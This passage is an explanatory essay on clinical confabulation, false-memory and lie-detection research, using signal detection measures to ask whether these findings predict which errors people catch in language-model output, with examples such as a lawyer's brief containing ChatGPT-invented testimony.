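# Whether research on human confabulation predicts which AI errors people will catch

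## Confabulation, false memory and how error detection is measured

Confabulation is filling a gap in knowledge or memory with a false statement, without intending to deceive. Neurologists and psychiatrists first used the word for patients, most with damaged memories, who give untrue accounts of their lives and believe them. Writers on artificial intelligence now also use it for the fluent falsehoods of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), although they disagree about whether it fits.

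One such patient is HW, a 61-year-old man who suffered widespread frontal lobe damage after an operation on a bleeding artery in his brain. In an interview reprinted in Moscovitch's *Confabulation* (1995), HW said he had been married for about four months, though his marriage had lasted more than thirty years. He also said he had four children, and the ages he gave for two of them, 32 and 22, were nearly correct. He explained that he and his wife had adopted the children. When the interviewer told him how long he had really been married, he found it very strange, and he soon said that he had been married before and divorced.

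In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, took on the appeal of a man convicted of murder and had ChatGPT summarise the trial. He gave it a computer-generated transcript and other case papers, assuming it would return "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including statements that the gunman wore dark trousers and a white shirt. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 in September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

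HW's story contradicted itself within a few questions, and his interviewer knew the medical record. The invented testimony was plausible for a witness, and a lawyer who had the transcript did not catch it. Psychologists have studied for decades how sincere false accounts arise and how well listeners spot them. Whether their findings predict which AI errors people will catch is a separate question. It matters for scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided), because supervisors need some idea of what human checkers overlook. People may miss model errors for the same reasons that they miss false memories. Alternatively, the cues that help people spot human invention may not work on model text, or success may depend mostly on what readers know and bother to check.

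### What clinicians mean by the word

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff first described confabulation in 1889, in patients with amnesia, most of them chronic alcoholics. Clinicians have never fully agreed on a definition. A review in Psychiatric Times, *Confabulation* (2009), collects definitions ranging from a falsification of memory in amnesia to an extreme form of lying, and settles on false or erroneous memories without the intent to deceive. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation need not even be false, because it can happen to match what took place.

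Memory loss usually accompanies confabulation, but many amnesic patients never confabulate, and the severity of the amnesia does not reliably predict who will. Clinicians have also reported confabulation in people with no memory deficit. The same review finds that frontal lobe damage is common among confabulators, but some show no sign of it, and standard tests of frontal function do not distinguish spontaneous confabulators from other amnesic patients.

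In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into provoked and spontaneous. Provoked confabulations come in response to a question or a memory test and resemble the mistakes healthy people make when they try to recall something after a long interval. Spontaneous ones come without prompting and are often grandiose or bizarre.

Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, thought this too coarse and in 2008 proposed four forms. The simplest is the intrusion, in which a person recalling a list of words includes some that were never on it. Momentary confabulations, the subject of most clinical reports, are false answers or remarks in conversation, such as HW's claim of a four-month marriage. Fantastic confabulations defy common notions of what is possible. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) describes a 34-year-old man with brain damage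 from a cardiac arrest who for weeks told stories of his missions as a spy and of a helicopter full of armed soldiers landing in his garden to kill him. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients are disoriented and act on their false ideas. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she was convinced that she worked at the hospital and had patients to see.

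These forms do not look like degrees of one disorder. Nahum and colleagues, Schnider among them, looked for all four in 29 patients with severe amnesia. The number of false words a patient added to a list did not correlate significantly with the number of false answers they gave to a questionnaire (r = 0.22). The man with the helicopter gave the most false answers but added only one false word. The sample was small and included only one fantastic confabulator. Still, a finding about one form may not apply even to other patients with amnesia, which is a reason for caution in applying confabulation research to another field.

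### Three accounts of the cause

The oldest account of confabulation, suggested by the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901, is that patients fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment. Schnider's group tested this with questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", to which any answer but "I don't know" has to be an invention. In their earlier work, patients who acted on their confabulations showed no special tendency to answer such questions. In the study of 29 patients, however, those who explained the non-existent items also gave more false answers about their own lives (r = 0.59), so gap-filling probably accounts for some momentary confabulation. Only 5 of the 25 patients who took the test invented anything. In HW's interview, Moscovitch separates the original claim of four months from the adoption, which he calls a secondary confabulation because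 it patches a contradiction. The need to patch a contradiction does not explain why HW said four months in the first place.

Moscovitch attributes confabulation to faulty retrieval. Some memories come back automatically in response to a cue. Others need a deliberate search, in which a person works out where and when something must have happened, retrieves a candidate memory, and checks it against what else they know. If brain damage impairs both the search and the check, the person gives a wrong memory as the answer. Patients confabulate about events from long before their injury as well as after it, which suggests that the memories were stored properly and the fault is in retrieving them. Critics cited by Psychiatric Times object that a general failure of search should damage general knowledge as much as personal memory, yet patients confabulate more about their own lives. A related theory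 attributes confabulation to poor reality monitoring, the judgement of whether a memory came from perception or from imagination and suggestion. But patients who do not confabulate can fail at this too.

Schnider's account concerns a step before any deliberate checking. In his main test, people watch a long series of pictures and report each one that repeats. Later they see the same pictures in a new order and must report only repeats within the second run. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity doesn't help. Healthy people do this almost without effort, while patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation increasingly mistake pictures from the first run for repeats within the second. Schnider concludes that part of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes above the eyes, normally flags memories that are irrelevant to the present within 200 to 300 milliseconds,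 before the person has recognised their content. When this process fails, an old habit such as going to work feels like something the person has to do today.

A second test supports Schnider's account. Patients had to predict which of two faces would carry a black disk, and to switch when the disk failed to appear. Those who acted on their confabulations stuck with the wrong face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other amnesic patients. His account is the best tested of the three, but also the narrowest. He says that only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty filter, and that most people with the typical orbitofrontal damage never suffer lasting confusion of this kind.

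### Lies, false memories and hallucinations

Unlike a liar, a confabulator believes what he says, which is why clinicians also call confabulation "honest lying". Listeners can mistake it for deliberate lying. A review in Psychiatric Times opens with Mr A, a 73-year-old in a nursing home whose memory had failed after a stroke. He told stories about the staff, including that they were sleeping with him, and the staff took the stories for deliberate mischief and called him a liar. Moscovitch notes that confabulations are as often coherent and commonplace as they are absurd, and that an examiner can detect the plausible ones only by asking the family or comparing what the patient said on another day.

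A false memory is a sincere recollection of an event, or part of one, that did not happen, and healthy people can have one. In a standard laboratory procedure, which Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott popularized in 1995, people study a list of words such as *bed*, *rest* and *tired*, and many later remember *sleep*, which was not on the list. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review, distinguishes false recall, which can happen to anyone, from confabulation, which researchers have mostly tied to clinical groups. The distinction is not sharp, because Kopelman's provoked confabulations and Schnider's intrusions both occur in healthy people. Unlike a false memory, a confabulation in the broad sense need not involve any feeling of remembering, as when a patient explains who Princess Lolita is.

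In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. Confabulation can look like hallucination. Some patients who are blind from damage to the visual cortex insist that they see well and describe a visitor who is not in the room, and Moscovitch counts this as confabulation about their lost sight. In AI research, "hallucination" has come to mean a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but note that these errors differ fundamentally from human perceptual experience.

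A language model uses patterns in an enormous body of text to calculate how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the words so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This procedure can produce a false answer in the same form as a true one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to give it only if known. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of those replies could not tell from it that it was a guess.

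### Measuring who catches what

To compare how well people notice errors, an experimenter needs two numbers. The catch rate is the share of false items that a checker marks as false. The false-alarm rate is the share of true items that the checker marks as false. Overall accuracy combines the two, so people with very different catch and false-alarm rates can have similar accuracy.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each check the same 100 statements from a chatbot, of which 50 are false.

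| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| False statements marked false (of 50) | 45 | 35 |
| True statements marked false (of 50) | 15 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% |

Ana and Ben are both right 80 times in 100. Ana misses 5 errors and Ben misses 15, but Ana rejects three times as many good statements. Most hospitals would want Ana to check drug doses. Accuracy also depends on how common errors are. If only 50 statements in 1,000 are wrong, and both people catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as before, Ana raises 330 flags, of which 285 are false alarms, and Ben raises 130, of which 95 are. Ana's accuracy falls to 71% and Ben's rises to 89%.

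Psychologists separate skill from leaning with signal detection theory, a method that grew out of research on the senses. The theory assumes that every statement gives the checker some impression of falseness, stronger or weaker. Impressions from true statements form one bell curve and impressions from false statements form another, further up the scale. The curves overlap, and the checker marks as false whatever passes a threshold. The measure d′ (d-prime) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

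d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula follows from the picture. If zero is halfway between the peaks and c is the threshold, the catch rate is the area of the upper curve beyond c, which is Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ converts a position back into a proportion. The false-alarm rate is the area of the lower curve beyond c, which is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Applying z to both rates and subtracting the second result from the first cancels c and leaves d′.

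For Ana, d′ = z(90%) − z(30%) = 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 using unrounded values. For Ben, z(70%) − z(10%) is also 1.81. They are equally good at telling false from true, and differ only in their threshold, which is −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Ana's is −0.38, meaning she is readier to answer "false", and Ben's is +0.38, meaning he is readier to answer "true". Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal d′. Someone who caught 49 of the 50 errors and wrongly flagged 19 of the 50 true statements would also score 80 out of 100, but with a d′ of 2.36.

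People judging whether a speaker is lying usually lean the same way as Ben. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled experiments with 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time. They identified 47% of lies (the catch rate) and 61% of truths, so their false-alarm rate was 39%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.2, a very small separation between lies and truths. The speakers knew when they were lying, so the figures don't directly estimate how well people catch honest mistakes, let alone errors in machine text.

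People can also lean towards calling items false. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* (2026), participants caught 79.2% of false news items but also rejected more than half of the true ones. The study reports a d′ of 0.33, while the pooled rates give 0.74 by the formula above. Neither value is very reliable, because each person saw only two false items. With two items, a catch rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%, so the analyst has to adjust those scores before averaging.

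Training can shift the threshold without changing d′. In the Bad News game, players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation, which is meant to help them recognise the tricks later. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) cites Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham's reanalysis of the available experiments, which found that in all but two cases the game made people more willing to call headlines false without making them better at telling false from true. Counting only the fake headlines that players rejected would have made the game look successful.

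A study that shows people only false items yields a catch rate but no false-alarm rate, and the formula for d′ needs both. A catch rate of 90% is compatible with a d′ of 2.56 if the checker wrongly flags 10% of true items, and with a d′ of zero if the checker flags 90% of them. Adding participants or false items would not help. Miller and Wolford (1999) addressed the opposite gap in memory research. In the word-list procedure, the critical word, *sleep*, is never on the list, so the experimenter learns how often people claim to remember it when it was absent, but not when it was present. People might have a real illusion of having seen the word, or they might be readier to say yes to a word that suits the list. To provide the missing comparison, Miller and Wolford added lists that included the critical word.

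Studies that plant errors in a longer text fall somewhere in between. The unaltered sentences can serve as the true items if the experimenter counts how many of them readers wrongly mark as errors. Studies also differ in what they call a hit. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) counts recognising a true item as a "hit", so its false alarms are false claims that people believed, which would be misses here. In this model, d′ is the same under either convention, but the sign of the response bias is reversed.

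## The view that people will miss AI errors as they miss false memories

Many explanations of lie detection start with how lying affects the liar. In 1969 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued that a liar has to hide both the feelings he is lying about and his guilt, anxiety or shame at lying, and that some of these feelings show anyway. They expected them to show most in the legs and feet and least in the face, which people control better. Someone who sincerely reports a false memory has no such feelings to hide. He tells the false story as he would tell a true one, so a listener who watches for signs of lying should find none.

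Like a sincere person who misremembers, a language model presents its false answers the same way as its true ones. The birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai looked just as the right one would have. If people miss false memories because they are told the same way as true ones, they should miss a model's errors too, whether or not the model believes anything. The psychologists whose experiments support the claim about false memories were writing about human speakers. Applying their work to AI is an inference that none of them makes in the studies described here.

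### Truth as the default

People do badly even when there is a lie to detect. The judges in *Accuracy of deception judgments* were right only 54% of the time, and accuracy varied little from study to study. Individual judges also barely differ in accuracy, as Hartwig and Bond note in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), so the average does not hide a large group of people who are good at detecting lies. Judges also can't tell when they are right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of only .04 between confidence and accuracy. Judges who tended to believe the messages were more confident, whether or not the messages were true.

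Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains the leaning towards "true" with his truth-default theory. According to the theory, people take what others tell them as honest and consider whether it is only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with facts they already know. The National Communication Association gives the usual reason for this habit. People who could not presume honesty could hardly communicate at all, but presuming it means that everyone gets fooled now and then. Bond and DePaulo likewise write that people accept most statements at face value and rarely ask whether they are authentic.

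The habit of believing what people say works well as long as most statements are honest. Experimenters usually make half of the statements lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with that in mind. If judges still classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly, their accuracy would be about 60% when nine in ten statements were true and about 48% when only one in ten was. Someone whose chatbot is usually right is in the first situation. Accepting its answers works most of the time, so he has little reason to stop, even though it leads him to miss the chatbot's errors.

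Levine's theory is about deception, but it extends to honest mistakes. Sincere speakers have no motive to deceive, which might otherwise put listeners on guard, and most readers have no reason to suspect that a chatbot wants to mislead them about a train time or a drug dose. Many people also underestimate how often honest speakers are wrong. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) cites a telephone survey of 1,838 Americans in which 63% agreed that memory works like a video camera and 37% agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict. None of the 73 memory experts who answered the same questions agreed with either statement.

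### Shaw's videos of true and false memories

Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, tested whether people can spot a false account when the speaker believes it. She used videos from an earlier experiment in which she and Stephen Porter implanted false memories in students over several interviews, through false information, imagination exercises and social pressure. The students came to describe events from early adolescence that had not happened, including assaults that brought them into contact with the police.

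Shaw chose eight of these students and used two videos of each, one describing an implanted memory and one describing a real event that the student's parents had reported. One man's false memory was of being attacked by a vicious animal, and his true memory was of the day the family dog died. Each judge saw the same person in both videos, so differences between speakers could not distract from differences between the memories. Shaw also matched the true and false accounts for length.

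The judges were nearly all undergraduates, 124 in Canada for the first study and 82 in England for the second. Before each video, which lasted about ten minutes, Shaw told them that all, some or none of the accounts might be real. Afterwards they decided whether the event had happened. This wording leaves open whether a false account would be a lie or a mistake, and Shaw accepts that some judges may have looked for lies. She argues that police and lawyers also ask whether something happened, and seldom ask whether a witness has a false memory.

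Judges correctly classified 57.26% of the false memories and 61.29% of the true ones in the first study, and 43.90% and 63.41% in the second. (Shaw's abstract gives 61.29% as the figure for false memories, but her results table gives it for true ones.) The false-alarm rates, meaning the share of true memories judged false, were therefore 38.71% and 36.59%. For the first study, d′ = z(57.26%) − z(38.71%) = 0.18 + 0.29, or about 0.47. For the second, d′ = z(43.90%) − z(36.59%) = −0.15 + 0.34, or about 0.19.

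Shaw knew of perhaps one earlier study of this kind, in which Campbell and Porter (2002) used memories of emotional childhood events. Observers correctly identified 60% of the false memories and 53% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.33. The table compares these results with the average for lies.

| | False accounts judged false | True accounts judged false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, *Accuracy of deception judgments* | 47% | 39% | 0.20 |
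| False memories, Campbell and Porter | 60% | 47% | 0.33 |
| False memories, Shaw, first study | 57% | 39% | 0.47 |
| False memories, Shaw, second study | 44% | 37% | 0.19 |

All four values of d′ are small. Ana and Ben, the imaginary checkers of chatbot statements, had a d′ of 1.81.

Shaw concludes that her judges did no better than chance at identifying false memories. That is a little too strong for the first study, in which 124 judges called 57.26% of the false memories false. She compared that figure with 50%, which ignores how often they called true memories false. They did that 39% of the time. If each judge's two verdicts are treated as independent, a gap that wide would be unlikely unless the judges had some ability to tell the memories apart. In the second study the gap was 7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

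After giving both verdicts, the judges learned that one memory was real and the other false, and chose which was false. In signal detection theory, the judge compares two impressions of falseness whose difference has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the expected share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2). That comes to 63% for the first study, where the judges were right 64.52% of the time. It comes to 55% for the second, but those judges were right only 31.71% of the time, well below chance, although their separate verdicts had distinguished true from false memories slightly better than chance. Shaw does not explain the reversal, but she suggests that comparing two memories may be no easier than judging them one at a time. Neither figure deserves much weight until someone repeats the test.

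The second study also varied what the judges could see and hear. Judges with sound and picture classified 53% of the false memories correctly, those with picture only 45%, and those with sound only 32%. The sound-only group accepted 68% of the false memories as real and 61% of the true ones. This is weak evidence that readers of chatbot text, who have only the words, will miss more errors. The sound-only group had only 28 people, and Shaw found no significant link between the medium and accuracy. Bond and DePaulo, with far more data, found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see.

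The table also poses a problem for the argument from sincerity. If people catch liars by noticing signs of concealment, false memories should be harder to catch than lies, since the speaker conceals nothing. Yet d′ is about the same for false memories as for lies, or higher. Either signs of concealment barely help listeners, or false memories have other signs that help slightly, perhaps in what the speaker describes. Campbell and Porter found that their accurate judges reported using more cues, especially non-verbal ones, but Shaw found no cue that was consistently associated with accuracy.

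### Jurors who had no warning

Shaw's judges knew that some of the accounts might be false. People listening to a friend, or reading a chatbot's answer for their own purposes, usually don't consider that possibility. *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that situation. It repeated a famous 1995 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell convinced some adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children.

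The 123 participants in Ireland each received four stories about their childhood. Three were true and came from an older relative. The fourth was an invented story about getting lost in a shopping centre and being helped by an elderly woman, and the relative had confirmed that nothing like this had happened. After a written survey and two interviews, the researchers judged that 35% of participants had a full or partial memory of the invented event. When asked directly, 14% said they remembered it, and another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened.

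Murphy and colleagues then showed extracts from the second interviews to 1,006 people recruited online as mock jurors. The extracts about the invented event came from 111 participants. Each juror read one person's account of a true event and another person's account of the invented event, and nobody warned the jurors that an account might be false. In one extract, a woman recalls running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old lady with grey hair and a navy skirt, and says it is strange that she remembers the skirt.

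Most jurors believed the false event had happened. They did so in 70% of cases when the speaker claimed to remember it, 60% when the speaker only believed it, and 58% when the speaker claimed neither. When the researchers classified the accounts themselves, belief ranged from 70% for full memories to 56% for accounts with no memory. Weighted by how common each type of account was, these figures give an overall rate of about 60%, so jurors caught about 40% of the false accounts. Murphy and colleagues report verdicts only on the false event, so the study shows how readily jurors accepted false accounts but gives no d′.

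Jurors could also doubt an event without doubting the speaker. They judged that the speaker was describing a memory in 39% of cases, and that the speaker either remembered or believed in the event in 80%. They judged that the event had really happened in only about 60%, so they must sometimes have decided that a speaker was sincere but wrong. A reader of AI text would be doing something similar by doubting a statement even though nothing about its wording seemed suspicious.

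Loftus and Pickrell's procedure may make these accounts unusually easy to believe. Getting lost in a shop is a common childhood experience, though jurors rated even the remembered versions at only about 52 out of 100 for plausibility. More importantly, the interviewer in the published extract begins by referring to the time the participant got lost in a named shopping centre, as if it were a fact. A juror who read that saw the interviewer, as well as the speaker, vouch for the event. This may be why more than half of the verdicts were "it happened" even for speakers who remembered nothing.

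Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, object that the task was unlike a trial. Real jurors hear cross-examination and instructions about credibility, and defence lawyers often tell them that witnesses may lie. These differences are a good reason not to apply the figures to courts, but they matter less for AI, because someone reading a chatbot's summary usually has nobody to challenge it for them.

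### The dispute over the implanted memories

A more serious objection is that many of the accounts were hardly false memories. Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts, and the psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin checked the 43 cases that Murphy's team had counted as false memories for six details of the invented story: the participant's age, being lost for a long time, crying, the location, the elderly woman and the reunion with the family. *Lost in the Mall?*, their paper, reports that participants explicitly recalled fewer than two of the six on average. A fifth of those with a "full" memory, and 58% of those with a "partial" one, did not recall being lost.

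Half of the 43 also described experiences that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. One told the interviewer that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence", and others said their own memory differed from the suggested one. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin estimate that only five participants, about 4% of the sample, could reasonably be said to have a false memory. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of earlier implantation studies, Brewin and Andrews (2016) found that 47% of participants reported some experience of remembering the suggested event, but only 15% were likely to have full memories of it.

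Loftus, Kimberley Wade and three colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that people reconstruct memories each time they recall them, so one would expect a false memory to contain fragments of real experience, general knowledge and guesswork. They added that even low rates of false memory can matter in practice. Murphy and her co-author Ciara Greene defended their method separately in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*. According to the summary by Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, Murphy and Greene argued that counting details gives the name of the shopping centre the same weight as being lost, and penalises people for leaving out things that nobody would mention in conversation. For instance, none of the participants with full memories gave their age.

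Both sides have a point, and the estimates of 4% and 35% measure somewhat different things. Someone who remembers crying in a shop, but in a different shop, has a false memory if the standard is that suggestion changed what he remembers, but not if he must remember an entire event that never took place. Neither team's coding was very consistent. Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders was 0.60 for Murphy's team and as low as 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

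A low implantation rate would not make the successfully implanted memories any easier to spot. The objection does, however, change what the jurors' verdicts mean. If most of the extracts came from people who were unsure or were recalling some other occasion, jurors seldom encountered a vivid and wholly false memory. They were accepting a commonplace event that the speaker partly endorsed, and some may have been responding to a real experience mixed in with the suggestion. The study is weak evidence that false memories look real. It is better evidence that people accept accounts by default, because belief fell only from 70% to 56% between accounts with a full memory and accounts with none.

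Shaw's results are less open to this objection. Other researchers, again including Wade, challenged her original claim that 70% of participants had formed false memories of committing a crime, and their stricter coding put the rate between 26% and 30%. But according to Shaw, they also classified all of the false accounts in her eight pairs of videos as false memories. Her judges therefore assessed the kind of account that the argument is about, although there were only eight such accounts.

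### What the view predicts for AI errors

Applied to AI, these findings predict low catch rates. If people separate a model's true and false statements about as well as they separate true and false memories, d′ should be roughly between 0.2 and 0.5. Readers with no bias toward accepting or rejecting statements would then catch 54% to 60% of errors, but would also wrongly reject 40% to 46% of true statements. Few people could use a chatbot while rejecting that many true statements. If they rejected only one true statement in ten, they would catch 14% to 22% of errors.

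If this view is right, people will also accept most errors without considering whether they are wrong. An experiment that asks readers to mark each statement true or false gives them a reason to doubt, so it may overstate how many errors they would notice in ordinary use. Stephen Aarons, the lawyer who filed invented testimony, had the transcript but wasn't looking for errors. Telling people that honest sources can be mistaken may not be enough to change this. In Helm's experiment with 411 mock jurors, a judge's short direction that a sincere and convinced witness may be wrong did not make jurors more likely to agree with basic facts about memory errors. A longer direction, with examples and explanations, raised from 49% to 71% the share who agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out a person they have seen in another context. But Helm was measuring what jurors knew about memory, and people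 can learn more about memory without getting better at recognising false memories. Shaw cites some evidence from Campbell and Porter that educational material on false memories can make judgement worse.

Finally, the view predicts that rereading a chatbot's answer for hesitation or an odd tone will barely help people spot errors, and that they will be no more accurate when they feel sure. Since people differ so little in how well they judge speakers, it should also matter little who the reader is. That last prediction is the easiest to test, because it fails if people who know the subject catch many more errors than people who don't.

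## The view that cues to human invention fail on model text

Any slight ability Shaw's judges had to spot false memories probably came from what the speakers described. People who saw something tend to describe it differently from people who only imagined it or heard about it, because seeing and imagining leave different traces in memory.

A language model never saw the events it describes. It produces colours, place names and phrases like "I think" because they are probable in that kind of text. If these features are as common in its false statements as in its true ones, a reader who relies on them will catch errors only by luck. This argument combines decades of experiments on human memory with a few recent studies of model text, and none of those studies contains the full argument.

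The argument depends on the difference between cue validity and cue use. Cue validity is how strongly a feature of an account, such as sensory detail, correlates with whether the account is true. Cue use is how strongly judges rely on that feature. According to this view, people keep using the cues when they judge model text, even though the cues are no longer valid.

### How people tell memory from imagination

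Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the theory of reality monitoring in 1981. It holds that people have to infer where a memory came from, because memories aren't labelled with their source. Memories of perceived events usually contain more detail about place, time and sensory qualities such as colour or pitch, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work involved. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers how a news story sounded but has no picture of it, and concludes that it came from the radio. People also use what they know about the world. In an example from *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, someone who remembers a flying pig can conclude that they imagined it.

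These differences hold only on average, and people make mistakes. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson describes an experiment in which people heard that a spy threw a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Later they were likely to "recognise" a sentence saying that the spy burned the document. They had inferred the burning while making sense of the story, and later mistook the inference for something they had heard.

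Listeners can't inspect another person's memory, but they can test a description of it the way people test their own memories. For example, they can check whether a witness mentions colours or explains how he worked out what must have happened.

### The yield sign

Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, showed 175 students 20 slides of an accident involving a car and a pedestrian. For 90 of the students, one slide showed a red Datsun at an intersection with a yield sign. The other 85 saw the same scene without the sign, then answered a questionnaire that asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the yield sign". A second questionnaire asked both groups whether they had seen a yield sign. Of the students who had seen it, 76% said yes, as did 25% of those who had not. Everyone who said yes then described the sign.

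Two raters checked each description for five features. The percentages count only descriptions in which both raters found the feature.

| | Saw the sign (68 descriptions) | Sign only suggested (21 descriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 18.34 words | 25.14 words |
| Sensory detail, such as colour or shape | 41% | 19% |
| Location | 59% | 52% |
| The witness's own thought processes | 3% | 29% |
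| What the sign was for | 1% | 14% |
| Hedges, such as "I believe" | 12% | 38% |

Most of this fits the theory except location, which Schooler and colleagues suspected their own question had supplied by placing the sign next to the car. The misled students used about as many words as the others to describe a white building that everyone had seen, so they weren't simply wordier people. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the misled students sensed how little of the sign they could picture and compensated by explaining what it was for or how they came to remember it.

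A second experiment, with 177 high school students and a stop sign, gave similar results. Descriptions of the suggested sign averaged 11 to 13 words, against 7 for the real one, and 55% of them contained sensory detail, against more than 80% for the real sign. This time the wording of the suggestion varied. Some students were asked whether the Datsun was "the same color red as the stop sign", and 58% of those who then reported the sign mentioned its colour, compared with 38% of those whose question had not mentioned it. The gap fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that a witness can pick up sensory detail from someone else's words, which is how a language model trained on text gets all of its sensory detail.

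Schooler and colleagues next asked 16 students to sort typed descriptions from the yield-sign experiment into real and suggested, with 21 of each. These judges had only the words, as a chatbot's readers do. They correctly classified 59% of the suggested descriptions and 60% of the real ones. With the suggested descriptions as the false items, d′ is about 0.48, almost the same as in Shaw's first study.

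The judges knew roughly what to look for. They cited sensory detail for 46% of their "real" verdicts, and confidence or the lack of it for more than half of their verdicts of either kind, but none mentioned length. They also misused a good cue. Thought processes appeared almost only in descriptions of the suggested sign, yet judges cited them for 22% of "real" verdicts as well as 34% of "suggested" ones. One judge decided that a witness must have seen the sign because she was "interested" in whether the driver would yield to it.

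A crude rule would have done at least as well as the judges, who averaged just under 60%. Marking every description that contained a hedge as suggested would have been right for about 38% of the suggested descriptions and 88% of the real ones, or 63% overall if there were equal numbers of each. Marking every description that mentioned thought processes would also have scored 63%, and marking every description without sensory detail would have scored 61%. These rules have an advantage because they were drawn from the same descriptions they are scored on, but the comparison suggests that the cues held a little more information than people extracted.

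In a fourth experiment, half of 40 new judges first read a summary of the differences. These hints raised the share of suggested descriptions that judges identified from 50% to 60%, while the share for real ones stayed at 63%, so d′ rose from 0.33 to 0.59. The same hints produced weaker results with the stop-sign descriptions. Judges with hints got 52% of the suggested descriptions and 57% of the real ones right, compared with 46% and 48% without. The hints raised d′ from −0.15, slightly below chance, to 0.23, slightly above it.

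### Detail, and why fewer cues can work better

Forensic psychologists have looked for similar signs in testimony. Udo Undeutsch, whose statement reality analysis Schooler and colleagues discuss, expected truthful statements to be concrete and rich in detail. His method and its successors deal mainly with witnesses who may be lying rather than mistaken. Liars, unlike people with false memories, have a reason to avoid details that someone could check, such as a card payment or a named companion. The absence of such details is therefore a cue that reality monitoring does not predict.

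Most supposed signs of lying barely distinguish liars from truth-tellers. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis of 88 behavioural cues with a median effect of d = 0.10. This is the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller in standard deviations, and at 0.10 the two groups overlap by 96%. The researchers therefore told people to use only the best available cue. In two of their nine studies, people read alibis from students, some of whom had just staged the theft of an exam. Readers who judged honesty in their own way were right 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was 65% to 67% with ratings of detail alone, and 69% or 70% with ratings of how checkable the details were.

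Of the results on judging speakers described so far, the best by a wide margin came from live interviews with 44 people. Interviewers scored each account for detail from 0 to 10 and accepted it if it scored 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of the truthful accounts and 67% of the deceptive ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.78, close to the 1.81 of the imaginary checkers Ana and Ben.

Other researchers have had less success with the rule. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated part of the work with 549 people. Judges who had an explicit rule for turning detail into a verdict scored 67%, but those who rated detail without such a rule scored 62.4%, no better than the 64.2% scored by judges who used four cues. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, a study of Arabic-speaking observers, only 23% of those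 advised to look for detail recognised a deceptive interviewee, compared with 43% of those without that advice. Even some specialists who regard the total amount of detail as the most diagnostic verbal cue think it unsuitable for practical use. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* points out that laboratories measure it by counting details in transcripts, which a border guard has no time to do.

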